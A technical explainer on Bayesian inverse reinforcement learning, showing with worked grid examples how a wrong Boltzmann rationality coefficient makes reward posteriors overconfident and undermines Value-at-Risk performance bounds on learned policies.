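# How a wrong Boltzmann rationality coefficient makes reward posteriors overconfident and breaks performance bounds

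## What is a reward posterior, and what does the rationality coefficient do in it?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. A learner, usually a robot or program that will later act on the person's behalf, watches demonstrations of a task and infers a reward function, which scores each situation and thereby ranks the possible ways of doing the task. Bayesian versions produce a probability distribution over reward functions rather than one best guess. The reward posterior is that distribution once the learner has taken the demonstrations into account. To compute it, the learner needs a model of how reliably people pick good actions. The usual model sets this reliability with a single number, the rationality coefficient β. A β of 0 describes someone who acts at random, and an infinite β describes someone who always picks a best action.

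### A six-cell room

Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning on a small grid with a rug in it. The example here uses an even smaller grid, with two rows of three cells. The robot starts in the top left corner, a rug covers the top middle cell, the goal is in the top right corner, and the bottom row is bare floor. The reward is −1 for entering a bare cell, −4 for entering the rug cell, and +10 for reaching the goal, which ends the trip. Moves always succeed.

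A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The return of a trip is the sum of the rewards along it. In longer tasks, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, but this trip is short enough not to need one. Crossing the rug gives a return of −4 + 10 = 6. Walking around it crosses three bare cells and gives −3 + 10 = 7, so the best policy walks around. The optimal action value, Q*(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the start, Q* is 7 for moving down and 6 for moving right, a gap of 1.

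The test tasks in the literature have the same components but are larger. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) used nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of terrain and a γ of 0.9. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slid sideways otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of terrain features, so learning the reward means learning the weights.

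Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes two uses for the inferred reward. A learner can carry on when the expert is absent, and an autonomous car that has inferred other drivers' objectives can better predict what they will do.

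Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the six-cell room, any penalty above 3 for crossing the rug makes the walk around optimal, so the penalty for someone who walks around could be 4 or 4,000. A reward of zero everywhere makes every trip optimal, so it fits any behaviour. This is the main reason to want a distribution over rewards, because a point estimate doesn't show how many other rewards fit the same behaviour.

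### From demonstrations to a posterior

Write D for the demonstrations, a list of state-action pairs, and R for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then reads

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The prior P(R) says how plausible each reward was before anyone demonstrated anything. The likelihood P(D | R) says how probable the observed actions would be if R were what the person wanted. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning the likelihood is usually

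P(D | R) = ∏ over (s,a) in D of exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)),

where b runs over all the actions available in state s, and Q* is the optimal action value under R. A modelled human who acts this way is a Boltzmann demonstrator. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still call this the standard model. The product form assumes that the person's choices are independent of one another once the values are given. The probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state drop out, because they are the same for every candidate reward.

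The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference between their values). The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding a constant to every action value in a state doesn't change them. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the better one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which gives the middle column of the table below.

| β | Probability of choosing the action that is better by 1 | Posterior probability that the rug costs 4 rather than 2, after one trip around it |
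|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column shows a small Bayesian inference. Suppose the learner knows every reward except the rug's, and initially thinks rug costs of 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the cost is 2, crossing the rug returns 8, which is 1 more than walking around it. If the cost is 4, crossing returns 1 less than walking around. The learner then watches one person walk around the rug by moving down, right, right and up. With β at 1, the first move has probability 0.73 under the high cost and 0.27 under the low one. The later moves add a little more evidence, because turning back towards the rug is a worse mistake when its cost is high. Multiplied together, the four moves have probability 0.48 under the high cost and 0.12 under the low one. The posterior probability of the high cost is therefore 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or about 0.81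 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

The person takes the same four steps in every row of the table, so the posterior moves from an even split to near certainty only because the assumed β rises from 0 to 5. At β = 0, the learner treats the steps as random, and the posterior equals the prior however long the demonstration runs. Jeon and colleagues point out that an infinite β turns each choice into a hard constraint that the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every alternative. In the room example, this rules out every rug cost below 3 and keeps the prior's relative probabilities for the costs above 3. With a finite β, the likelihood rises gradually with the rug cost instead of jumping at 3, and a larger β makes the rise steeper.

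In tasks of realistic size, nobody can write the posterior in closed form. Brown and Niekum instead sample from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves through the space of reward weights and visits probable regions more often. Each candidate set of weights requires solving the decision process again to get its Q* values. The samples are also used to compute the bounds on policy performance that later sections examine, so any effect β has on the posterior carries over to the bounds.

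### Where the model comes from

The likelihood above goes back to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, which introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) lists a dozen works that arrived at exponential choice probabilities from different motivations, including the maximum-entropy approach of Ziebart and colleagues (2008). Psychologists and economists had long used the same formula for human choice. Jeon and colleagues add a justification that gives β a concrete meaning. They consider a satisficing agent, which settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many choice distributions fit that description. The one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the stated shortfall, is the Boltzmann distribution, and a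 larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, a β of 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27 and a β of 5 to one of 0.007.

This derivation supports the model as a default for someone who knows only the average shortfall, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow the exponential pattern. It also shows that β depends on the units used to measure reward, because the shortfall ε is an amount of reward.

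### Why β has no meaning until the reward has a scale

Return is a sum of rewards. Doubling every reward therefore doubles every return and every Q*, and leaves the best policy as it was. In the likelihood β appears only multiplied by Q*, so for any positive number k

β × Q* under the reward kR = kβ × Q* under the reward R.

If we double the rewards in the six-cell room, they become −2 for the floor, −8 for the rug and 20 for the goal, and the gap at the start becomes 2. A demonstrator with β = 0.5 in this room chooses each action with the same probability as one with β = 1 in the original. No number of demonstrations can distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, because demonstrations carry information only about the product of β and the reward.

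How this affects the learner depends on whether the reward's overall size is free. Suppose it is free and the prior on each reward weight is a bell curve centred on zero with width σ. Assuming 2β instead of β then gives the same posterior as keeping β and widening the prior to 2σ, except that every reward is half as large. Apart from the scale of the rewards, multiplying the coefficient by some factor therefore has the same effect as multiplying the prior's width by that factor.

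Comparing β across tasks can be misleading because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. In experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, the demonstrators have a β of 3 in a spacecraft-landing task and 5 in a highway-driving task. The prior on rewards starts with a standard deviation of 50 in the landing task, where a crash carries a 100-point penalty, and 1 in the driving task. Multiplying β by this standard deviation gives 150 for the lander and 5 for the driver, so the driver's higher β doesn't mean the driver is more reliable.

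The alternative is to fix the scale of the reward. Brown and Niekum do this by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1. They need some such rule because they want to bound policy loss, the return a policy gives up compared with the best one, and rescaling the reward could make that loss any positive size. Once the scale is fixed, rescaling the reward can no longer compensate for a change in β. The coefficient becomes a separate claim, which can be false, about how often the human will take the lower-value action when the values differ by a given amount. We can then distinguish the true coefficient β* that describes the demonstrator from the coefficient β̂ that the learner assumes, and ask what happens when they differ. If the scale is free, we can answer that question only after specifying the width of the prior.

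Fixing the scale also changes which values of β look large. The weights in the six-cell room (1 for floor, 4 for rug, 10 for goal, ignoring signs) sum to 15. Dividing them by 15 shrinks the gap at the start from 1 to 0.067, so a demonstrator who had a β of 1 now has a β of 15, even though their behavior is the same. This partly explains the range of published values. Ghosal and colleagues note that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Brown and Niekum report values between 25 and 500 in earlier work with expert demonstrations, and use 100 themselves when the demonstrations are perfect. A β of 100 treats a gap of 0.05 the same way a β of 5 treats a gap of 1, so we can't tell which of two papers assumed a more rational human without knowing their reward scales.

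Even if rewards were on the same scale, β values from different papers would not be comparable, because the papers use β in different likelihoods. Ghosal and colleagues replace Q* in their model of demonstrations with a "soft" value, which accounts for the person's future randomness and adds a bonus for it. That bonus does not grow with the reward, so for demonstrations of several steps, multiplying the reward and dividing β by the same number no longer leaves the likelihood unchanged. Bıyık applies the exponential to whole trajectories, as do Jeon and colleagues in their main formula, so the person chooses once among complete paths instead of choosing again in every cell. With β = 1 and a rug penalty of 4, the walk around the rug has probability 0.48 when modeled as four separate decisions and 0.73 when modeled as a single choice between the two direct routes.

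Notation for the coefficient also varies. Brown and Niekum write c, others write α, and some use the inverse, 1/β. The inverse is properly the temperature, so a high temperature means noisy choices. But Bıyık calls β itself a temperature hyperparameter, and a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will think that a higher β means noisier choices, when it means less noisy ones.

### Coverage, overconfidence and misspecification

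When the true reward is known, as it is in simulation, we can check a posterior by measuring its coverage. A 90% credible interval for the reward of a cell is a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the range contains the true value. For an upper bound on policy loss, coverage is the share of trials in which the true loss stays below the bound. Brown and Niekum call this "accuracy" and measure it over 200 random grids. A posterior is overconfident when its coverage falls short of the stated probability, so a narrow posterior is not overconfident if it contains the truth as often as it should. High coverage alone doesn't make a bound useful, because a bound set far too high can have perfect coverage.

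Coverage is correct on average if the prior matches the way true rewards arise, the likelihood matches the way demonstrations arise (β included), and the posterior is computed accurately. Bajgar and colleagues ran a test that isolates the last condition. On 100 random 8×8 grids, they drew the true rewards from the prior and generated five short demonstrations per grid with β = 2, the value the learner assumed. The 90% intervals from ValueWalk, a sampling method that serves as their reference for the true posterior, contained the true reward 88.8% of the time. Their own faster approximation, QVIRL, reached 90.1%, and an older one, AVRIL, reached 52.1%. AVRIL's posterior is overconfident because the method ties the rewards to a single estimate of the action values and so discards most of the uncertainty. Since β was correct in this test, low coverage alone does not show that β is wrong.

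If β is wrong, the model is misspecified, meaning that at the settings the learner assumes, the likelihood cannot reproduce the demonstrator's actual behavior. In the mild case, the person is a Boltzmann demonstrator with a different β. The learner might then be able to infer β along with the reward, which is a question for a later section.

In the harder case, no single β fits the demonstrator. For one experiment, Brown and Niekum generated demonstrations by taking an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With two actions to choose from, such a demonstrator picks the better one 90% of the time, however much their values differ. A Boltzmann demonstrator would need a β of 2.2 to do that when the values differ by 1, and 22 when they differ by 0.1.

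Real people depart from the model in more complicated ways. Bıyık describes his earlier work, in which people in risky situations consistently favoured caution or gambling, even when that was suboptimal. He also cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Even if the car inferred the reward behind such a passenger's own driving perfectly, it would not be the reward the passenger wants the car to pursue.

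## How is a performance bound computed from a reward posterior, and what does it promise?

Before a robot acts on what it has learned, its owner will want to know how much worse its policy could do than the best possible one. This difference is the loss of the evaluation policy, the policy the robot would actually use. The learner can't calculate the loss directly because it depends on the human's true reward, which is unknown. But it can calculate the loss under any candidate reward, and the posterior gives the probability of each candidate. Together these give a probability distribution over losses, and a high quantile of that distribution, called the Value-at-Risk, can serve as an upper bound.

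With only two candidate rewards, we can find the bound by hand. In the six-cell room, one demonstrated trip around the rug and an assumed β of 1 gave a probability of 0.81 that the rug's penalty is 4 and 0.19 that it is 2. If the robot also walks around the rug, its loss is 0 when the penalty is 4, because walking around is then the best policy. When the penalty is 2, crossing is better by 1, so the loss is 1. The 95% Value-at-Risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. Here it is 1, because the probability of zero loss is only 0.81. If the learner instead assumes a β of 5, the same demonstration raises the probability of zero loss above 0.99, and the bound falls to 0.

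### The algorithm

Brown and Niekum (2017; AAAI 2018) turned this idea into a practical method for tasks with too many candidate rewards to list. The method takes the demonstrations, an evaluation policy and an assumed β, and has four steps.

1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best achievable return and subtract the return of the evaluation policy. The result is the loss the policy would have if that reward were the true one.
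3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉.

Here α is the quantile of interest, such as 0.95. The number z depends on a second setting, 1−δ, and is 1.645 when 1−δ is 0.95. The brackets mean rounding up.

The first step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the reward weights. At each step of the walk, the sampler proposes a small change that keeps the weights' absolute values summing to 1, and accepts or rejects it based on how it changes the posterior probability. Brown and Niekum run 10,000 steps. They discard the first 100, which depend on where the walk started, and then keep every 20th, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate samples. This leaves N = 495 samples.

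For α = 0.95, Nα is 470.25 and the square-root term is 4.85. Multiplying that term by 1.645 gives 7.98, so the formula gives 477.7, which rounds to k = 478. The bound is the 478th smallest loss, with 17 larger losses above it. A plain estimate of the 95th percentile would use the 471st.

The extra seven positions guard against the sampled losses happening to be low. Each sampled loss falls below the posterior's true 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution. The 478th loss is at or above the percentile as long as at most 477 samples fall below it. Brown and Niekum approximate the probability of this with a normal curve. An exact binomial calculation gives 94% for the 478th loss and 96% for the 479th, so k should strictly be 479, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

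### Two different probabilities of 95%

Both α and 1−δ are often set to 0.95, so they are easy to confuse. Setting α to 0.95 means the posterior gives a 95% probability that the policy's loss under the human's reward stays within the bound. The 1−δ level concerns only the sampling. If we reran the random walk many times on the same demonstrations, about 95% of the runs would produce a bound at least as high as the posterior's true 95th percentile.

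Drawing more samples reduces the second source of error. The reported loss is at the 96.6th percentile of the sample with 495 samples, and would be at the 95.2nd with 49,500. With unlimited samples, the safety margin would vanish and the bound would equal the posterior's 95th percentile. The two-reward example above had no sampling error, but its bound was still 1 or 0 depending on the assumed β. Neither probability accounts for the chance that the likelihood is wrong.

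The binomial calculation behind the sampling margin assumes that the 495 losses are independent draws from the posterior. If the kept steps are still correlated, they carry less information than 495 independent draws. If the walk has never reached some probable region of rewards, the margin doesn't account for the losses there.

### What a correct model guarantees

If the prior and the likelihood are right, β included, the posterior quantile does have a guarantee. By Bayes' rule, once we know the demonstrations, the true reward R* is distributed according to the posterior. The true loss then follows the posterior's distribution of losses, so it falls at or below the α quantile with probability at least α. Since this holds for every possible set of demonstrations D, it also holds on average:

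P(loss under R* ≤ the α quantile given D) ≥ α,

where the probability runs over both the true reward and the demonstrations.

The guarantee is an average over people with different rewards, so it can fail for some of them even when the model is correct. Suppose the rug costs 4 in nine households out of ten and 2 in the tenth, and the learner knows these proportions. It sees only a person's first move and correctly assumes a β of 1. If the person moves down, away from the rug, the probability of the high cost rises to 0.96. If the person moves towards the rug, it falls to 0.77. Walking around is still the better choice in both cases, but the 95% bound on its loss is 0 if the person moved down and 1 if they moved towards the rug.

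In homes where the penalty for crossing the rug is 4, walking around it loses nothing and the bound always holds. Where the penalty is 2, the true loss is 1, so the bound holds only if the person heads for the rug, which happens 73% of the time. Coverage across all the homes is 97%, well above the target, but the bound fails 27% of the time in homes where the penalty is 2.

The argument also requires that whoever chooses the evaluation policy knows nothing about the true reward beyond what the demonstrations show. A policy computed from the posterior satisfies this. Brown and Niekum also tested policies that don't, by taking the best policy under the true reward and changing its action to a bad one in up to 64 of the 81 grid cells. After one optimal demonstration, coverage dropped as the number of bad actions grew, except with the very conservative 99% quantile. After nine demonstrations,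 coverage stayed above 95% even for the worst of these policies. The bound can therefore hold when the guarantee doesn't apply, but the evidence for this comes only from experiments on these grids.

The computed posterior may also differ from the one in the theory. Brown and Niekum delete repeated state-action pairs because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given cell, removing the repeats only makes the posterior wider. But if the demonstrator makes the same good move nine times and a bad move once in that cell, it gives the mistake as much weight as all nine good moves combined.

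### Results when β suited the demonstrator

Brown and Niekum first tested the bound under favourable conditions. They drew each grid's true weights uniformly from the set the learner's prior covered, so the prior was correct. The demonstrations were perfect, which corresponds to an infinite true coefficient, and the learner assumed a β of 100. The evaluation policy was the best one under the most probable reward. Over 200 random grids, the bounds based on the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles were almost always above the true loss and became tight after a few demonstrations.

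They compared these bounds with a worst-case bound that doesn't use β. It uses a policy's feature counts, which are the expected discounted number of visits to each kind of terrain. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward weight. Since the weights' absolute values sum to 1, the evaluation policy can fall short of the demonstrator by at most the largest difference between their counts for any one terrain. This bound held in every grid but was much looser, because it allows for the most damaging reward even when the demonstrations make that reward very unlikely. It also requires an optimal demonstrator and a good estimate of the demonstrator's counts.

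A simulated driving task shows that worst-case bounds can mislead. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and stayed on the road. It then ranked a safe driver, a driver who ignored other cars and a driver who tried to hit them. Their 95% Value-at-Risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the right order. Their worst-case bounds were 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, which puts the safe driver last. The safe driver preferred the right-hand lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and this difference outweighed the rarer collisions in the worst-case bound.

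Older guarantees use Hoeffding-style inequalities, which limit how far an average over demonstrations can differ from its expected value. Brown and Niekum repeated the grid experiment with a policy from a feature-matching algorithm to compare their bound with one of these guarantees, by Syed and Schapire. All the bounds in the table use 95% confidence, and the values are averages over 200 grids.

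| Bound | After 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% Value-at-Risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% Value-at-Risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The largest possible loss in these grids is 10, because the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 per step, and a loss of 1 at every step adds up to 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The bounds in the bottom row therefore hold for any policy. The Syed and Schapire bound would need about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10, and 23,146 to match the 95% Value-at-Risk bound from a single demonstration.

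The Hoeffding-style bound needs neither a prior over rewards nor a value of β. It limits how far the policy can fall below the demonstrator's performance, whatever the reward is. The Value-at-Risk bound is 150 to 360 times tighter in this comparison because it makes much stronger assumptions. Its 98% coverage shows that those assumptions worked for perfect demonstrators with a β of 100, but not that they would work for a less reliable demonstrator.

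### Bounds from preferences

The algorithm is slow because every sampled reward requires solving the whole decision process again. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this with a method called Bayesian REX. It learns from comparisons: someone ranks pairs of trajectories, and the likelihood of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

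exp(β × return of A) / (exp(β × return of A) + exp(β × return of B)).

The method needs only the returns of the two trajectories, so it doesn't have to find the best policy. In the Atari experiments, it first trains a neural network to summarise the screen in 64 numbers, then samples only the weights on those numbers. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. With the standard method, a single sample would have taken more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

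Bayesian REX gives a lower bound on the policy's return, usually the 5th percentile over the posterior, rather than an upper bound on its loss. A policy can have a good lower bound and still be far from the best one, because the method does not compute the best policy's return. The notation can also mislead, because δ in this paper is the posterior quantile itself, and the method has no separate allowance for sampling error.

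Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four agents of increasing skill at the shooting game Beam Rider. The lower bounds rose with the agents' true scores, from 7.9 to 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5. A fifth policy did nothing until the game timed out. Its true score was 0, but it had the highest average return under the posterior, 102.5, so choosing a policy by average return would have selected it. Its lower bound was −1,557, far below those of the other four.

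In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, far more than the others, but had the worst lower bound, −370. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the demonstrations didn't rule out that hitting the higher bricks was bad. A policy that never released the ball had a lower bound of 1.0, higher than that of the weakest agent that did play. Adding one ranked example each of the high-scoring policy and the idle policy changed their bounds to 289 and −13.5, respectively.

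These tests check how well the bounds rank agents, not how often they hold. The learned returns and game scores are in different units, so we can't check whether a lower bound of 31.5 held for an agent that scored 2,587. Brown and colleagues say that the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate.

The coefficient is part of that last condition. The researchers set both β and the length of the weight vector to 1, which implies nearly faultless labels because the returns are sums over hundreds or thousands of steps. For example, the two weakest Beam Rider agents had average returns of 17.1 and 22.7 under the posterior. For two trajectories that far apart, a β of 1 implies that the person picks the better one 99.6% of the time. This assumption was reasonable here because the researchers ranked the demonstrations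 by true score, but it would need separate evidence if people labelled them.

### Using the bound to decide when to stop

A loss of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

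normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return).

Normalised regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. The person teaching the robot chooses a threshold, such as 0.3. After each demonstration, the robot samples from the posterior, computes the Value-at-Risk of its normalised regret, and requests another demonstration if the result is above the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it has enough demonstrations.

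Normalising the regret cancels the reward's scale, because doubling the reward doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The scale still affects the likelihood, where β multiplies the action values. Normalisation makes the threshold easier to understand, but the probability of meeting it depends on β as much as before.

In simulated tasks with optimal demonstrations, Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy agrees with a held-out set of demonstrations. On the grid and driving tasks, their rule was almost always right about whether the regret was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The unchanged-policy rule often needed even fewer but was wrong much more often, because redundant demonstrations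 can also leave the policy unchanged. The Hoeffding-style bounds would have required between about 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the threshold and the bound used.

In a test with 11 people, the rule used a threshold of 0.3 and an α of 0.95. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, significantly smaller shares than the other rules needed. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 on average, which was higher than for the other rules, but not statistically significantly so. The study reported only the ratings and the number of demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about coverage with real people.

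If the model is right, checking the bound after every demonstration does not make the posterior miscalibrated, because the calibration argument applies to whatever demonstrations have arrived when the robot stops. Repeated checks do increase the risk from sampling error, since each one is another chance to underestimate the quantile. If the posterior is overconfident, the robot stops too early and doesn't ask for demonstrations that might have shown the policy to be bad. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before teaching begins, in which the robot estimates how suboptimal the person is and adjusts β.

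*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar et al., 2025) studies a learner that chooses which demonstrations to request. It bounds in advance the expected number of demonstrations the learner needs before its policy is "probably approximately correct", which means close to the best with high probability. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrations. The learner favours requests with a high expected information gain, averaged over the responses its model predicts. An error in its model of the demonstrator can therefore affect both which demonstrations it requests and what it concludes from them.

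### When the posterior itself is inaccurate

Sampling from the posterior becomes impractical in large tasks, so researchers use approximations. These can be overconfident even when β is correct, as AVRIL was in the coverage test by Bajgar and colleagues. They checked the intervals for the expert's action probabilities as well as for the rewards, and measured how well a cautious policy built from each posterior would do in bad cases. The last column of the table gives that policy's average return over the worst 10% of rewards, according to the reference sampler, ValueWalk. On its scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best policy under the true reward.

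| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals for rewards | Coverage of 90% intervals for action probabilities | Cautious policy's return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 88.8% | 91.0% | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 14.0 |

ValueWalk's slight shortfall on rewards may come from the design of the grids. The tenth of the cells with the highest rewards are terminal, so a trip ends there, but the learner's prior is the same for every cell.

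AVRIL did badly even after tuning. Bajgar and colleagues adjusted the setting that controls how tightly its rewards must agree with its single estimate of the action values, choosing the value that brought it closest to the reference on ten separate grids. In a smaller example with nine cells, the posterior was very sensitive to this setting. At 0.1 it was essentially the prior, and at 0.5 almost all the uncertainty disappeared. At 0.2, the value they used, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64. A Value-at-Risk bound computed from such a posterior would leave out most of the rewards under which the policy could do badly, and drawing more samples from it would not recover them.

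QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, but its cautious policy does noticeably worse than ValueWalk's in the worst cases. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL reproduces the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its centre. A 95% or 99% Value-at-Risk bound depends on those extremes, so it can be wrong even when the method's 90% intervals for individual rewards pass a coverage test.

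## How does a wrong coefficient sharpen or flatten the posterior after a few demonstrations?

Even a perfectly accurate sampler gives the wrong posterior if the learner assumes the wrong β. We can calculate the error exactly in the six-cell room. As before, the penalty for crossing the rug is 4 or 2, with equal prior probability. Moving down from the start, to walk around the rug, is therefore 1 better than moving right if the penalty is 4 and 1 worse if it is 2. This time the learner watches three trips and records only the first move of each.

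### Three first moves

To a learner that assumes a coefficient of β̂, a move down is exp(β̂) times as probable if the rug costs 4 as if it costs 2. Each move down therefore multiplies the odds of the high cost by exp(β̂), and each move right divides them by the same amount. After n trips, k of which begin with a move down, the logarithm of the odds is

log [P(cost 4) / P(cost 2)] = β̂k − β̂(n − k) = β̂(2k − n).

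The table gives the resulting posterior probability that the rug costs 4.

| Assumed β̂ | Two moves down, one right | Three moves down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.9999997 |

The same three trips leave a learner with a low β̂ undecided and one with a high β̂ almost certain. A learner with a β̂ of 5 is more confident after a two-to-one split than a learner with a β̂ of 1 is after three identical choices. For a given β̂, the posterior depends only on how many more trips chose one move than the other. A learner that assumes 1 needs a lead of five trips to reach a posterior probability of 0.993, and a learner that assumes 0.2 needs a lead of 25. The three choices can also come from three different cells without changing the result, provided the two rewards disagree by 1 in each.

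Which of these learners is calibrated depends on the demonstrators' true coefficient, β*. Suppose β* is 1. Three trips then split two to one 59% of the time, and the majority points to the true cost in 73% of those splits. The learner that assumes 1 assigns exactly this probability to the cost the majority favors. The learner that assumes 0.2 assigns it 0.55, which is underconfident, and the learner that assumes 5 assigns it 0.993, which is badly overconfident. A 95% bound computed from the overconfident posterior would ignore the low cost. In 18% of all sets of three trips, most of the moves favor the wrong cost, and the learner that assumes 5 then gives that cost a probability of at least 99.3%.

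In this example, the two rewards differ by the same amount in opposite directions, so β̂ affects how strongly the posterior favors a cost but not which cost it favors. A tie leaves the posterior at 0.50 whatever β̂ is. If the rewards differ by unequal amounts, β̂ can also change which cost is favored. Suppose the candidate costs are 4 and 3.1, so that moving down is better by 1 or by 0.1, and the person moves down twice and right once. With a β̂ of 1, the learner gives the cost of 4 a probability of 0.52. With a β̂ of 5, it gives that cost only 0.04, because a person that reliable would rarely move right when doing so loses 1, but might well do so when it loses 0.1.

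*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general rule for this kind of compensation in a model where choices depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward. To a learner that assumes β̂, a demonstrator with coefficient β* appears to have β*/β̂ times the real reward, provided the learner's limit on reward size allows it. A learner that assumes 5 when the truth is 1 would therefore need a reward gap of 0.2 instead of 1 to explain the choices. No such reward is available when the only possible costs are 4 and 2, so the whole error shows up as excess confidence.

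### Three propositions about a single choice

Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating the coefficient did more harm than underestimating it. They use three propositions to give intuition for this result, each about a person who picks one option from a set.

1. If the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every finite β̂. In other words, no other candidate makes the observed choice more probable.
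2. The robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases.
3. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ increases.

All three hold when one person makes one move and the rug costs either 4 or 2. Outside that example, each needs a qualification.

The proof about optimal people starts from the fact that an optimal choice has at least as much true reward as every alternative. It concludes that the true reward gives this choice a higher score, exp(β̂ × reward of the choice), than any other candidate reward does, and therefore a higher likelihood. But the starting fact only compares choices under the true reward, so it doesn't establish how the same choice scores under other rewards. The step from score to likelihood also omits the denominator, which varies with the reward.

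The costs of 4 and 3.1 show the gap in the argument. If the true cost is 3.1, an optimal person moves down. With a β̂ of 5, that move has probability 0.62 under the true cost and 0.993 under a cost of 4, so the true reward isn't the maximum-likelihood estimate. This happens for every finite β̂ above 0. Fixing the length of the reward weights at 1, as Ghosal and colleagues do in their grids, doesn't prevent it, because the two options can still have nearly equal rewards when most of the weight is on terrain that neither touches.

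When a person chooses optimally from m options, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at least 1/m and never falls as β̂ rises. Perfect demonstrations are therefore at least as likely under the true reward as under random choice, although another reward can make them more likely still.

For suboptimal choices, the proof compares the chosen option with a better one. If the choice is worse by Δ under the true reward, its likelihood is at most exp(−β̂Δ), since the denominator includes the better option. This bound falls exponentially as β̂ grows, but the likelihood itself can rise first. For example, if a person in a cell with four moves worth 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 takes the move worth 0.9, the likelihood of that choice is 0.25 when β̂ is 0, rises to 0.40 when β̂ is 3, and falls to 0.27 at 10 and 0.007 at 50. So a near miss is good evidence that the person is fairly reliable, and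 strong evidence that they are not close to perfect.

A low likelihood reduces the posterior probability of the true reward only if some other candidate gives the data a higher likelihood. Suppose the rug costs 4 and the learner, assuming a β̂ of 5, sees two moves down and one mistaken move right. These moves have a probability of only 0.007 under the true cost. Under a cost of 2, two of the three moves would be mistakes and the probability would be about 150 times smaller, so the posterior still strongly favours the true cost. It can favour the wrong cost when mistakes outnumber or outweigh good choices, which is quite likely when the learner has seen only a few choices.

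### Does confidence always grow with β̂?

Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the posterior. For two rewards, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain. After the two-to-one split between costs of 4 and 2, the entropy is 0.99 bits when β̂ is 0.2, 0.84 when β̂ is 1, and 0.06 when β̂ is 5.

This measure comes from *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), which defines a robot as overconfident if its entropy is lower than that of an ideal learner with the correct model of the person. If the true coefficient is 1, the ideal learner here has 0.84 bits of entropy left, so 0.06 bits is too low and 0.99 is too high.

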